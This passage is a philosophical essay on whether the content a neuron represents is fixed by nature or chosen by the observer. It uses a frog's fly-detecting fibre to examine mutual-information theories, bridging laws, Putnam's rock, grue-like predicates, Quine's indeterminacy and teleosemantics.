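The merging rule also means that several descriptions can tie for the most information, because splitting a category never lowers the information. {fly, pellet, other} does as well as {small dark moving thing, other}, and so does a description that separates small dark moving things on Tuesdays from those on other days. One can exclude these needless distinctions by asking for the coarsest description that keeps all the information, which statisticians would call a minimal sufficient statistic. It can be found by starting with a detailed list and merging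 stimuli that have the same response probabilities until none are left to merge. In the pond with pellets, this gives {small dark moving thing, other}.

The coarsest list that keeps all the information is a good candidate for a description that the observer does not choose. Any list that keeps all the information must separate stimuli to which the neuron responds differently, and the coarsest one separates no others. Two observers who start with the same initial list and the same recordings must therefore arrive at the same grouping, even if they are interested in different things about frogs, though they can name the groups as they like.

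But they do have to begin with the same list. Suppose the pond contains dark corners, perhaps the tips of floating leaves, like those that excited the fibre in Lettvin's recordings, and that these were counted under "everything else". A corner is in view 0.05 of the time and makes the fibre fire with probability 0.46. The rest of "everything else" is in view 0.70 of the time and makes it fire with probability 0.01. The average for "everything else" is still 0.04, so an observer who never thought of corners would notice nothing wrong. An observer who gave corners their own category would find 0.60 bits instead of 0.52. The coarsest description has two categories on the first observer's list and three on the second's.

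Eliasmith's example of H1 raises the same difficulty. When several lights flash in quick succession, they create an illusion of movement, and H1 responds although nothing has moved. Eliasmith says that H1 misrepresents in this case, because its firing over all conditions depends most on velocity. That verdict requires real motion and rapid flashes to be separate entries on the list. If H1 responded to both in the same way, merging them would lose nothing, and the coarsest description would no longer distinguish real motion from the illusion. Eliasmith acknowledges the worry in a footnote and takes it up elsewhere.

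The result also depends on which environment one samples, and the number of bits is especially sensitive to this. If a laboratory shows the frog pellets as often as flies, each with probability 0.125, "fly or not" carries only 0.20 bits, although the frog is the same. The grouping is less sensitive because it depends on how the fibre responds to each stimulus, not on how common the stimulus is. But it can still change if a stimulus never appears, so in the pond without pellets nobody could discover that {fly, other} leaves anything out.

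Eliasmith warns that a poor selection of stimuli can badly distort the measured relation between stimulus and response. In the extreme case, an experimenter who shows only one stimulus can learn how the neuron responds to it, but the mutual information between stimulus and response is zero because the stimulus never varies. Eliasmith recommends showing stimuli about as often as they occur naturally.

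However, it isn't obvious which part of nature should count. Heemskerk quotes an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. On Earth, boiling is a good sign that water is at 212 °F. Across the whole universe it is probably a better sign of other temperatures, because air pressure differs elsewhere. For the frog, one could sample the pond where it lives, every pond its species lives in, or the ponds of its ancestors. Usher thinks scientists manage in practice by using a neutral context and assuming that situations favouring one candidate balance those favouring another. He adds that his theory depends only on the order of the candidates, not their exact scores. That helps when one candidate is far ahead, but it doesn't determine which situations are neutral between a fly and a pellet.

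No two stimuli affect a real neuron in exactly the same way. If pellets make the fibre fire with probability 0.8, merging them with flies loses about 0.002 bits of information. Keeping them separate for such a small difference would be pedantic, but the mathematics doesn't determine how small a loss can be ignored, so somebody has to choose a threshold.

### Can the animal supply the list?

If the starting list came from the animal, the observer would no longer make most of these choices. Usher's limit to kinds "known by the network" would have this effect. If the frog cannot tell flies from pellets, its list is something like {small dark moving thing, other}. One entry then clearly satisfies the first inequality, by 0.9 to 0.04, because "fly" and "pellet" are no longer separate entries that can tie.

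But that depends on what counts as the network. The convexity fibre may respond alike to a fly and a pellet while the frog's other kinds of fibre respond differently to the two, perhaps because of the fly's wings. The frog as a whole would then distinguish flies from pellets, and the tie would return. Considering only what the single fibre can distinguish would avoid the tie, but it would give us the coarsest description again.

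This approach may also be circular, because knowing a kind ordinarily means being able to represent it, and we wanted the list of kinds an animal knows in order to find out what it represents. Usher can answer that content depends mainly on how an animal is disposed to categorise things, which an experimenter can test without first knowing what its neurons mean. She could reward a frog for snapping at flies but not at pellets, and see whether it learned the difference. If it did, she would then have to say whether it already knew the two kinds before the training. She might also never think to try pellets. That would limit what she found out about the frog without changing its abilities, so a realist can accept this much dependence on the observer.

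Heemskerk proposes a more elaborate way to restrict the list. Heemskerk uses the name maxMI for the rule that a neuron represents whatever it shares the most mutual information with. Scientists need two restrictions to apply this rule properly.

The first is that an external variable may only take values to which the system responds differently. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond best to lines of a certain length. If such a cell responds the same way to all longer lines, the variable should not distinguish between them. For the frog's fibre, this rules out {fly, pellet, other} and the domain with the Tuesdays. This requirement has much the same effect as requiring the coarsest description.

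Heemskerk applies a matching rule to the neuron, counting as its response whatever the next cells react to. The spikes of a ganglion cell in the retina all have about the same voltage, so their size gives the next cell no information, but that cell may react to their rate or timing. In the pond, flies and pellets might produce the same number of spikes in different rhythms. They would then be different stimuli for the frog only if the cells in its tectum were sensitive to rhythm.

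Many external variables still survive the first restriction, including "fly or not", "food or not" and "small dark moving thing or not". The second restriction is that a variable must be able to help explain some capacity to which the neuron contributes. Heemskerk uses the philosopher Robert Cummins's notion of function, on which a part's function is what it now contributes to a capacity of the whole system, whatever it evolved or learned to do. Neuroscientists seem to assign functions this way. In one experiment that Heemskerk cites, researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of ferrets into the auditory system. The ferrets could perform visual tasks, and the researchers attributed a visual function to the auditory system, although it had not evolved one.

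Several candidate representations could explain the same capacity. Heemskerk gives the example of picking up a mug. A person wearing glasses may represent a mug handle, but without them may represent only something vaguely like a handle, which is good enough if the mug is close. Both are candidates, and mutual information is supposed to show which one the brain uses. In the same way, a frog could feed itself with a signal for flies, for food or for small dark moving things. In the invented pond, mutual information is highest for "small dark moving thing", at 0.52 bits, compared with 0.37 for each of the others.

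An obvious objection is that function still depends on the observer, who chooses which capacity to explain. A pigeon's wings help it fly and may also help keep its eggs warm, so their function seems to depend on which of these a biologist is studying. Heemskerk discusses versions of this objection by Karen Neander and Ori Hacohen, who argue that Cummins's functions exist only relative to what someone is trying to explain.

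Heemskerk's reply begins by distinguishing two kinds of pragmatic choice. A scientist may pick a description because it is easy to communicate, in which case nothing about the animal can show that she picked wrongly. She may also pick it as a hypothesis about which part of the system produces what she wants to explain, and that hypothesis may be mistaken. Choosing wings to explain flight is a testable choice of the second kind.

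When light hits a receptor in the eye, the receptor's voltage drops and it releases less of the chemical glutamate. A scientist could treat either change as the receptor's response. Heemskerk answers that the two are so tightly related that the rest of the brain probably cannot tell the difference, so the scientist may measure whichever is convenient. By the relabelling rule, if each voltage corresponds to one quantity of glutamate, both carry the same information about the light.

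Heemskerk accepts that the wings have two functions, and holds that they had both before any biologist studied them. A neuron can likewise have two contents. Hacohen notes that the same cells in the visual area V1 help an animal detect the orientation of lines and discriminate contrast. Heemskerk thinks such a cell probably represents both, with different parts of the brain using different contents at the same time, and that scientists who speak of "the" content mean the one relevant to what they are explaining.

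I agree that a scientist's interests select among functions without creating them. But the reply still allows many descriptions of a single capacity. The frog's snap is an instance of feeding, of catching flies and of striking at small moving objects. Heemskerk's theory gives the same answer under all three descriptions as long as "small dark moving thing" stays on the list of candidate variables. If someone insisted that only nutritionally relevant variables could explain feeding, the list would shrink to {food, not food}. Heemskerk has grounds to resist this, since a signal for small dark moving things clearly could explain how frogs feed. But with the shorter list, the answer would be "food" before anyone measured the neuron's activity, because there would be no competing candidate.

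### Causes too close to the senses

"Small dark moving thing" has had the highest dependence so far only because the candidates haven't included a cause closer to the fibre. Artiga and Sebastián object that a neuron's statistical dependence is normally strongest with causes close to the senses, or even inside the brain. For example, the activity of a group of face-responsive neurons in the fusiform face area depends on faces, but it normally depends even more on the earlier neurons in the thalamus that respond when a face is in view. By the rule of highest dependence, the group in the face area would represent activity in the thalamus. Even if we exclude brain states, the group's activity will still tend to depend at least as much on "face-looking thing" as on "face".

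The pond example shows why this happens. A small dark moving thing can affect the fibre only by casting a small dark moving patch on the retina. Suppose it always casts one, and shadows and the like cast one at a further 1 in 30 of all moments. If the fibre fires with probability 0.9 when there is a patch and never fires without one, all the earlier probabilities are unchanged. But "patch or no patch" carries 0.69 bits about the firing, against 0.52 for "small dark moving thing or not". In general, when a distant cause acts on a neuron only through a nearer one, the nearer one carries at least as much information about the firing.

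Eliasmith suggests excluding any cause whose link to the neuron is part of the brain's own computation. Artiga and Sebastián reply that many people define computations as operations on representations, so we would need to know which brain states are representations before we could apply the test. They add that the test excludes too much, because some brain states represent other states of the brain or body, and too little, because light and things that look like faces are outside the brain and so remain on the list of candidates. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds doesn't obviously help either. If photons count as a natural kind, they stay on the list, and if they don't, no term covered by his theory could refer to them.

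Heemskerk concedes that an organism may share more mutual information with nearby properties than with distant ones, and relies on functions to exclude the nearby ones. The studies that Heemskerk considers explain capacities such as recognising faces, which by definition involve something outside the animal. Heemskerk argues that if such an explanation is accurate, the brain is using information about the distant item and not about the nearer ones. But where an explanation could be given in terms of nearby causes alone, the content may be indeterminate between them and the distant one.

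The frog looks like a case of that kind. The patch on its retina, the fibre and the muscles are enough to explain why it snaps, but an explanation of how it gets fed has to include something in the pond. Whether the patch belongs on the list therefore depends on whether the fibre's function is to make the frog snap or to get it fed. The number of bits cannot settle that, since it only shows that the fibre carries more information about the patch than about anything in the pond. Artiga and Sebastián also think that functions could help to fix the right distance, but they doubt that information would then still have an important role in the theory. It would keep a modest role, because even after the fibre's function has limited the list to things in the pond, the frog's responses to pellets count in favour of "small dark moving thing" over "fly".

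## What must a bridging law do to make a content attribution correct?

The measurements of the frog's fibre relate what is in the pond to how the fibre fires, and neither is described using the word "represents". Anyone who says that the fibre represents a fly has to connect that word to the firing, and anyone who adds that "small dark moving thing" would do equally well has to connect both descriptions to the same firing. The argument for letting the observer choose relies on bridging laws to make these connections. Philosophers worked out most of what such laws require while studying how one science can explain the laws of another.

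### Nagel's account of reduction

In 1961 the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel proposed that one theory reduces to another when the laws of the first follow logically from the laws of the second. But the two theories often use different terms. The gas law relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its temperature, while the mechanics of molecules has no term for temperature. A law about temperature can't follow from premises that don't include the term, so the derivation needs an extra premise connecting the two vocabularies.

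Take an ideal gas with pressure p and volume V, made of N molecules with mean kinetic energy E. Mechanics shows that

pV = (2/3) × N × E

The bridging law is E = (3/2) × k × T, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Substituting for E gives pV = N × k × T, which is the gas law.

*Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* gives the textbook version of the requirement. For each concept F in the laws of the theory we want to reduce, the other theory must have a concept P that applies to exactly the same things:

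∀x (Fx ⇔ Px)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, Nagel also wanted bridging laws to be well established and not arbitrarily chosen. Some critics object that his model applies only to full-fledged theories, which biology and neuroscience often lack. *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann, 2010) defends the model as the right analysis of how one theory reduces to another.

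Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, points out that if a reduction succeeds, any prediction that follows from the higher-level science also follows from the lower-level science together with the bridging laws. This is probably the best support for the premise that bridging laws carry predictions from one vocabulary to another. But Fodor has in mind reduction to a lower level, for example from psychology to neurology. The frog's observers want to move between descriptions at the same level, from "fly" to "small dark moving thing", so they need two bridging laws, one linking each description to the same neural state.

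### Definitions, identities and correlations

Suppose the zoologist says that the fibre represents a fly if and only if it fires above a certain threshold. According to Nagel, a statement of this form might express a connection between meanings, a convention, or a fact.

The argument needs a bridging law that states a factual link between the fibre's rate of firing and what it represents. The link isn't one of meaning, because people can understand "represents a fly" without having heard of convexity fibres. If the zoologist has simply decided to use the phrase for that rate of firing, the link is a convention. Then nothing about the frog could show that she was wrong, but she also wouldn't have told us anything about the frog. Her colleague who thinks that the fibre represents Tuesday could adopt a convention just as easily.

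A factual link may be an identity or a correlation. Fodor explains that if a psychological event and a physical event are merely correlated, they could be two different events that always occur together, and the psychological one might not be physical at all. If they are identical, there is only one event, which we describe in two ways.

In the frog, a particular case of representing a fly could plausibly be identical to a particular burst of spikes. It is much less plausible that the general types, representing a fly and firing above the threshold, are identical. A nerve fibre in the frog's leg could fire above the threshold without representing a fly, so they can't be the same thing. What the burst represents presumably also depends on how the fibre is connected to the eye and the muscles, and perhaps on its history. The zoologist's law is therefore best read as a correlation that holds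 for this kind of fibre in its usual place.

### Linking propositions in vision science

Vision scientists have their own version of bridging laws, statements that relate physiological states to perceptual states. Davida Teller's *Linking Propositions* (1984) sorts these statements into five families. In the identity family, stimuli that put the visual system into the same state look the same, so stimuli that look different must put it into different states. Another family relies on analogy, as when a scientist notices that some cells' responses resemble a perceptual effect and infers that the cells explain it.

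*Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* (2013) finds the identity principle in an 1881 letter by the biologist T. H. Huxley. Nearly all neuroscientists accept that different perceptions require different brain states, but they can't yet test this because nobody can say with confidence when two brain states are identical.

Even a well-confirmed identity principle would not give us a label for the frog's fibre. If a fly and a pellet put the frog's whole visual system into the same state, we could conclude that the frog sees them alike, but we still wouldn't know what it sees them as. Analogy suggests "bug perceiver", the label Lettvin's group was tempted to use, but it supports "pellet perceiver" almost as well.

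People can tell researchers what they see, which provides some evidence about human perception that doesn't come from neurons. *Neural Decoding and "Inner" Psychophysics* (2016) recommends testing the link between mind and brain by applying psychological models to neural activity and using them to predict behaviour. Frogs can't report what they see, so researchers can only test predictions about what they do.

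### The chain from pond to snap

The zoologist and the physicist each need three laws to get from the pond to the frog's behaviour:

| Link | "Fly" | "Small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus to neural state | If a fly crosses the fibre's patch, the fibre fires above the threshold. | If a small dark moving thing crosses the fibre's patch, the fibre fires above the threshold. |
| Neural state to content term | The fibre represents a fly if and only if it fires above the threshold. | The fibre represents a small dark moving thing if and only if it fires above the threshold. |
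| Content term to snapping | If the fibre represents a fly, the frog snaps. | If the fibre represents a small dark moving thing, the frog snaps. |

The two content laws together imply that the fibre represents a fly if and only if it represents a small dark moving thing. This lets anyone translate the zoologist's law about snapping into the physicist's, and back. The translation works because both content laws are "if and only if" statements about the same neural state. If the zoologist had tied "fly" to the rate of firing and the physicist had tied "small dark moving thing" to its rhythm, they would have needed another law connecting rate to rhythm.

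The stimulus laws don't translate so easily. A fly crossing the patch is a small dark moving thing, so the physicist's law implies the zoologist's. But the zoologist's law covers only flies, so one could derive the physicist's law from it only by adding that every small dark moving thing in the pond is a fly.

Now someone dangles a pellet. The physicist's laws predict that the fibre will fire and the frog will snap, but the zoologist's laws make no prediction, because her stimulus law covers only flies. (When she predicted this snap in the earlier example, she was relying on Lettvin's recordings as well as her own laws.) If she strengthens that law to "the fibre fires if and only if a fly is there", the pellet is a counterexample. She has to add a clause about error, on which the fibre also fires above the threshold for a pellet and, when it does, represents a fly that isn't there.

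She will need another clause for dangled meat, and another for the corner of a dark square. She could instead say that the fibre fires for anything small, dark and moving, and misrepresents whatever is not a fly. That is much neater, but it includes the physicist's stimulus law.

This doesn't refute the "fly" theory. Any theory that allows for error needs an account of when errors happen, and the content term is rarely enough to provide one. To explain why someone took a cow for a horse, we mention the poor light and the cow's outline. The physicist will need a clause about error too, because an electrode can make the fibre fire when there is nothing in view. Still, only the zoologist needs a law in the other's vocabulary to predict the response to pellets as well as the physicist does.

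### Laws that come too cheaply

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, describes a simple way to treat a physical device as an adder. We assign numbers to its states so that going into the state for *n* and then the state for *m* causes it to go into the state for *n* + *m*. But Egan notes that such mappings are easy to find, so philosophers who want representation to be a real feature of the brain usually require a further natural relation between a state and what it represents.

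In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. His argument shows how easy it can be to find a mapping. Chalmers (1996) sets it out step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* before criticising it.

Consider a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock that we watch from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from outside keeps altering the rock, so it is never in the same total physical state twice. We can therefore group its states by minute and call the groups s₁ to s₇. We define *a* as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and *b* as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". Over the seven minutes, the rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*. If we map *a* to A and *b* to B, the rock alternates between A and B, as the machine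 does. To match a different machine, we only have to group the rock's states differently.

Putnam's argument is about automata, but the same method works for contents. Suppose that a fly passes a rock beside the pond only in the second and fifth minutes. We define *c* as "s₂ or s₅" and say that the rock represents a fly whenever it is in *c*. The rock is now in *c* exactly when a fly passes, so its states match the flies more closely than the frog's fibre does.

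Another trick is to change the content term and leave the physical states alone. It comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, whose example Davidson discusses in *Mental Events*. Something is "grue" if it is green and we observe it before a certain time, or if it is blue and we don't observe it before then. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But nobody concludes that emeralds examined later will be blue.

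We can define a similar concept for the frog's fibre. Call something a "flellet" if it is a fly that appears before noon today or a pellet that appears after noon. If a researcher spends the morning showing the frog flies, the recordings will support "the fibre fires for flellets" as well as "the fibre fires for flies". Emeralds seen after the specified time refute the grue hypothesis because they aren't blue, but recordings made after noon won't refute the flellet hypothesis, because the fibre fires for pellets as readily as for flies.

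### What would make a law good enough?

Chalmers's main objection to Putnam is that a machine's rules have to hold however it comes to be in a given state, and have to cover states it never enters. The rock went from *a* to *b* during those seven minutes, but with slightly different weather it might have gone somewhere else. Our fly-representing rock fails for a similar reason. If the fly had arrived in the third minute instead of the second, the rock would not have been in *c* when the fly came, but the frog's fibre would still have fired.

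Supporting such counterfactuals is necessary but not very demanding. Chalmers himself shows that Putnam could meet the objection by choosing a slightly more complicated object. The object needs a clock, which passes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the dial's spare settings cover states that the automaton doesn't happen to enter. Any object with both parts implements every automaton that takes no input.

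A clock would not help the rock represent flies, since a clock doesn't respond to them. A fly's shadow on the rock does depend on the fly, and would still have done so if the fly had come at another time, but hardly anyone would say that the rock therefore represents flies. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, notes that such correlations are everywhere, including correlations with disjunctive properties such as "a fly or a moving black dot". Requiring counterfactual support rules out coincidences but none of these correlations.

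This test does not rule out "flellet" either, because the fibre would have fired if a flellet had appeared at any time of day. We could also require that the fibre would not have fired for anything else. "Flellet" fails this stricter test because the fibre also fires for flies in the afternoon, but "fly" fails it too because the fibre also fires for pellets. The zoologist defended "fly" with a general clause about error, and the same clause works for "flellet": the fibre fires for anything small, dark and moving, and misrepresents whatever is not a flellet.

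Davidson thinks it would be a mistake to ban words like "grue" and "flellet" from laws altogether. He defines an "emerire" as something that is an emerald if we examine it before the chosen time and a sapphire otherwise. He sees no reason to deny that "All emerires are grue" is lawlike, since it follows from the laws that emeralds are green and sapphires are blue. In his view, whether a predicate is suitable for a law depends on which other predicates it is paired with.

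Imagine a frog with one fibre that fires only for flies and another that fires only for pellets. The state "the first fibre is firing and it is before noon, or the second is firing and it is after noon" would track flellets perfectly, in actual and counterfactual circumstances alike. An experimenter could still show a problem with this state by stimulating each fibre at different hours. The combined state would play no part in the frog's behaviour unless the frog's muscles stopped responding to the first fibre at noon and began responding to the second.

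So predicting the results of new interventions is a better test than fitting the recordings, and it would exclude many contrived states. It is less useful for choosing between content terms, because the "fly", "small dark moving thing" and Tuesday theories all predict that an ordinary frog will snap when its convexity fibre is stimulated.

*Neuro-cognitive multilevel causal modeling* (2024) defines a cognitive state as a "causally meaningful abstraction of a neuronal state", where a concept is causally meaningful only if one could in principle fix its state to a specific value. "Represents a fly" seems to qualify, since a researcher can switch it on by making the fibre fire. But according to the two content laws, this always switches on "represents a small dark moving thing" too, so no intervention on the fibre can separate the two.

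One possible requirement is that nobody repair a law one case at a time. This would count against a zoologist who adds separate clauses for pellets, meat and corners. Davidson describes a similar pattern in attempts to define belief through behaviour. Suppose we say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he answers "yes" when someone asks him. We then have to add that he understands English, noticed the question, meant to answer it, and so on, and each addition uses another mental term.

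Davidson separates generalisations that we can sharpen in their own vocabulary from those that we can sharpen only by changing vocabulary. The physicist's stimulus law is of the first kind, at least to begin with, because Lettvin's group could sharpen it by stating how large the thing must be and how it must move. The zoologist's law is of the second kind, because she has to mention size, darkness and movement to say when a fly will excite the fibre and what else will. This favours "small dark moving thing", but only modestly, because Davidson supposes that most practical knowledge and most science can be sharpened only by changing vocabulary.

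The hardest requirement to meet is independent evidence for the law. We can measure a gas's temperature with a thermometer, without knowing anything about its molecules, and then check whether it varies with their energy as the bridging law predicts. To check the zoologist's content law in the same way, we would need to find out when the frog represents a fly without looking at the fibre. The frog's snap can't provide this evidence, because we can predict the snap from the fibre's activity without mentioning what the frog represents.

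The evidence would have to come from a theory of content. A teleosemanticist, for example, might argue that the fibre is there because it helped the frog's ancestors to catch flies. This would rule out "flellet", since flies fed those ancestors in the afternoon as well as in the morning. It might also favour "fly" or "food" over "small dark moving thing". But then the theory of content determines which attribution is correct, and the bridging law only states the result.

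### Are there any such laws?

Davidson and Fodor raise the opposite worry, that bridging laws between psychology and the brain are not cheap but impossible.

Davidson argues that there can be no strict laws connecting mental and physical events. When we say what someone believes, we have to fit the belief with the person's other beliefs, desires and intentions, and we revise the whole set to keep the person reasonably rational. Physics has no counterpart to that standard. If we tied each belief to a physical state once and for all, we could no longer revise our interpretation as we learned more about the person.

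Davidson argues that mental events are physical. He assumes that mental events cause physical ones, and that a strict law covers any two events when one causes the other. That law must be physical, so the mental event must also have a physical description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains that earlier identity theorists thought we needed psychophysical laws to identify mental events with physical ones, whereas Davidson's argument depends on there being none. If this is right, a burst of spikes could be a case of representing a fly without any strict law connecting the two, so a content attribution could be correct without a strict bridging law to support it.

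However, Davidson's argument concerns beliefs, desires and other attitudes of rational agents. Researchers don't revise a theory of the frog's convexity fibre to make the fibre more rational, so the argument doesn't clearly apply to the frog. Davidson also allows rough generalisations. If mental events of one sort have usually accompanied physical events of another, we often have good reason to expect the same in future.

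He accepts that several ways of interpreting a person may fit the evidence about equally well, perhaps with no objective grounds for preferring one. But he doesn't think an observer may just pick one and stick to it, because new evidence may force a change. A permanent choice would have to be acceptable in the light of all possible evidence, and we are never in a position to make such a choice.

Fodor argues that the same psychological state may occur in very different physical forms. His main example is Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. The law is about monetary exchanges, which people can make with wampum, dollar bills or cheques. A physical description that covered every possible exchange would be a long list joined by "or", and Fodor doubts that such a list could appear in a law of physics. Similarly, a toad, a fish and a frog might all represent flies with quite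 different neurons. "Represents a fly" would then correspond to "neural state 1 or neural state 2 or neural state 3", which is not a kind in neurology.

One reply is to settle for local laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reduction describes a proposal by David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim that human pain might be one neural state, lizard pain another and octopus pain a third. The laws in the table are already local, since they concern one kind of fibre in one kind of animal. We could predict the frog's snaps from them, but we couldn't use them to explain what frogs and toads have in common when both represent flies.

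Another reply is to accept the long lists and identify a psychological kind with the whole disjunction of physical kinds that realise it. (Sober's *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (1999) also criticises Fodor's argument.) But Putnam's argument about the rock depended on this kind of disjunction. Accepting every disjunction would mean that the rock represents flies, while rejecting them all might leave no psychological state with a bridging law. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would solve this problem, which is partly why he relies on counterfactuals.

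Fodor's own position suggests a better criterion. He requires only that bridging statements be true generalisations, not that they be laws. He also expects the lower-level science to explain why such different physical states have the same effects. Neurology might well explain how different cells in a frog and a toad both lead to a snap at a passing insect. But nothing in physics would explain why s₂ and s₅ belong together, because we grouped them only after seeing when the flies came.

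### Laws with exceptions

The laws in the table are not strict, meaning that they allow exceptions. Lettvin's original recordings would have refuted a strict version of "if the fibre represents a fly, the frog snaps", because his frogs sat still under a moist cloth while their convexity fibres fired.

Shea thinks that laws with exceptions may be enough. On Shea's account, a naturalistic theory has to show how content depends on physical facts and provide illuminating explanatory connections between content and properties that are not mental or semantic, but it doesn't have to reduce content to anything. Bridging laws that hold only other things being equal would be compatible with this, as they are in many sciences that nobody has reduced to physics.

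The clause "other things being equal" could be used to excuse any failure. A defender of the Tuesday theory might say that the fibre fires for Tuesdays, other things being equal, and that other things are not equal on Wednesdays. Fodor's view of exceptions addresses this problem, because he expects the lower-level science to explain them. A physiologist can explain why a frog under a moist cloth doesn't snap without mentioning flies, but nobody can give a similar explanation of what is abnormal about Wednesdays.

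But the same remedy doesn't tell us whether the pellet is an exception. The zoologist says it is, and she can explain the exception by pointing out that a pellet on a thread casts the same sort of patch on the retina as a fly. The physicist uses the same optics to explain why the fibre responded as it normally would.

### One device, two sets of good laws

In an example from Shea, we know a system's workings completely and still cannot rule out either of two sets of laws, so the problem is not confined to the frog. The system is a device with two input screens that show coloured shapes. It cuts each shape on the first screen into as many pieces as there are shapes on the second, and each shape on the second into as many pieces as there are shapes on the first. Then it merges the pieces in pairs, one from each screen, and displays the results.

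Suppose the first screen shows 2 shapes with a total area of 6, and the second shows 3 shapes with a total area of 9. The device cuts the 2 shapes into 3 pieces each and the 3 shapes into 2 pieces each, giving 6 pieces from each screen. It then merges the pieces and displays 6 shapes with a total area of 15. The device has multiplied 2 by 3 if the number of shapes matters, and added 6 and 9 if the area matters.

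Both descriptions have excellent bridging laws. The laws hold for any shapes put on the screens, predict what will happen if someone interferes with the pieces halfway through, and need no corrections. Unlike the frog's content terms, the two descriptions can't be translated into each other, because the number of shapes doesn't determine their area. Both descriptions are true of the device, but they don't settle whether its output represents 6 or 15.

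Shea answers that what the device computes depends on the task it is used for. It is an adder if a printer uses it to work out how much ink some patterns need, and a multiplier if a teacher uses it to show children how to multiply. Shea counts this as a fact about how the device is embedded in its surroundings, though in both cases those surroundings include people with purposes. In *Content is pragmatic*, a response to Shea's later book, Egan argues that Shea's theory gets determinate contents only by appealing to pragmatic considerations. Nobody uses the frog as the printer and the teacher use the device, so a realist has to find the frog's task in its surroundings, which contain flies, pellets and a stomach to fill.

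## Can one description be right when its rivals predict the same behaviour?

If "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" made different predictions about the frog, an experiment could choose between them. Whether they do depends on what we count as two theories of content being equivalent:

- They are locally equivalent if they make the same predictions in the environment where the animal actually lives.
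- They are equivalent under intervention if they make the same predictions whatever an experimenter does to the animal or its surroundings.
- They are explanatorily equivalent if they explain the same things equally well.

Rival descriptions are often locally equivalent because useful properties tend to occur together. In the invented pond without pellets, every small dark moving thing is a fly and every fly is food, so all three labels predict the same snaps. *Problems of representation II* (Ryder, 2009) describes a similar overlap, in which a brain state that carries the information that a tuba is present also carries the information that a brass instrument is present.

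Experiments can often decide between descriptions that fit the observed behaviour equally well. If a French horn doesn't produce the state, the state depends on tubas and not on brass instruments in general. Presenting a pellet to the frog is a similar test, so rival descriptions less often agree about the results of interventions. The zoologist's description can still agree with the physicist's if it includes her general clause about error, but only because that clause contains the physicist's law.

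It is harder to judge whether two descriptions explain equally well. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that researchers can agree about what an organism responds to and how it behaves, and still disagree about what it represents. For example, they argue about whether infants represent other people's beliefs or merely track their behaviour. The description "food" might explain why snapping keeps frogs alive, and "small dark moving thing" might explain why they snap at pellets.

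The argument for letting the observer choose needs more than rival descriptions that predict the same behaviour in the situations observed so far. "Fly" and "small dark moving thing" may work equally well as descriptions of what a frog's brain state represents only because nobody has tested the frog with a pellet.

### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that rival translations of a language could pass every possible test. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist tries the word in other situations and finds that people agree to it exactly when a rabbit is in view.

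"Rabbit" is the obvious translation of "gavagai", but "undetached rabbit part" fits just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts attached to it. So does "rabbit stage", meaning a brief slice of a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one. The linguist could point at the ear and then at the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But she must first translate "same", and the word she chooses might mean "belongs to the same animal as". She can keep any of the three translations if she adjusts enough of her others.

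Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still disagree. He thought a linguist could never find out which manual was right because no fact made either one right.

We can invent similar rivals for the frog. Whenever a fly crosses the fibre's patch, so do undetached fly parts, and no experimenter could dangle one without the other. "Fly" and "undetached fly part" are therefore equivalent under intervention, even without a clause about error. But an experimenter can separate "fly" from "small dark moving thing" by dangling a pellet, which fits only the second description, so Quine's example doesn't show that the choice between those two is free.

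The frog differs from Quine's speakers in other ways. The linguist could save a strange translation by changing how she translated other words, whereas a nerve fibre isn't part of a language. Neuroscientists can also look inside the animal. A reader commenting on The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* suggests that the visual system may keep a running index of the objects it is tracking. Assigning one index to a penny would be evidence that the system represents a penny and not two undetached halves. Quine could answer that one index might equally well stand for one pair of halves.

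Quine believed that even all the physical facts would not determine a single correct translation. If he was right, nothing about the frog's wiring or ancestry could settle what its fibre represents. But his conclusion applies to our own words too, so it gives no special reason to doubt that frogs represent flies.

### What evolution selected the detector for

Teleosemanticists hope the frog's evolutionary history can settle the matter. Fodor argues in *Against Darwinism* that it can't if the candidate properties are coextensive, meaning that exactly the same things have them. Suppose the black dots around a frog are always flies. A frog that snaps at black dots then eats as many flies, and has as many offspring, as one that snaps at flies.

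Fodor distinguishes between selecting a mechanism in frogs that catches flies and selecting it *for* catching flies. If evolution selects a mechanism that catches flies, and all the flies are black dots, it has selected a mechanism that catches black dots, but it doesn't follow that evolution selected the mechanism for catching black dots. To decide what the selection was for, we would have to know which frogs would have done well if most of the dots had been airgun pellets.

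A human breeder's intentions can settle such questions. Fodor imagines Granny, who grows zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots, but she selects them for their price because that is what she has in mind. Natural selection has no intentions that could settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why this matters for realism. We could describe the detector's function as detecting flies or as detecting small dark moving things, but if its content depends on which we choose, the theory hasn't shown how content arises from natural facts alone.

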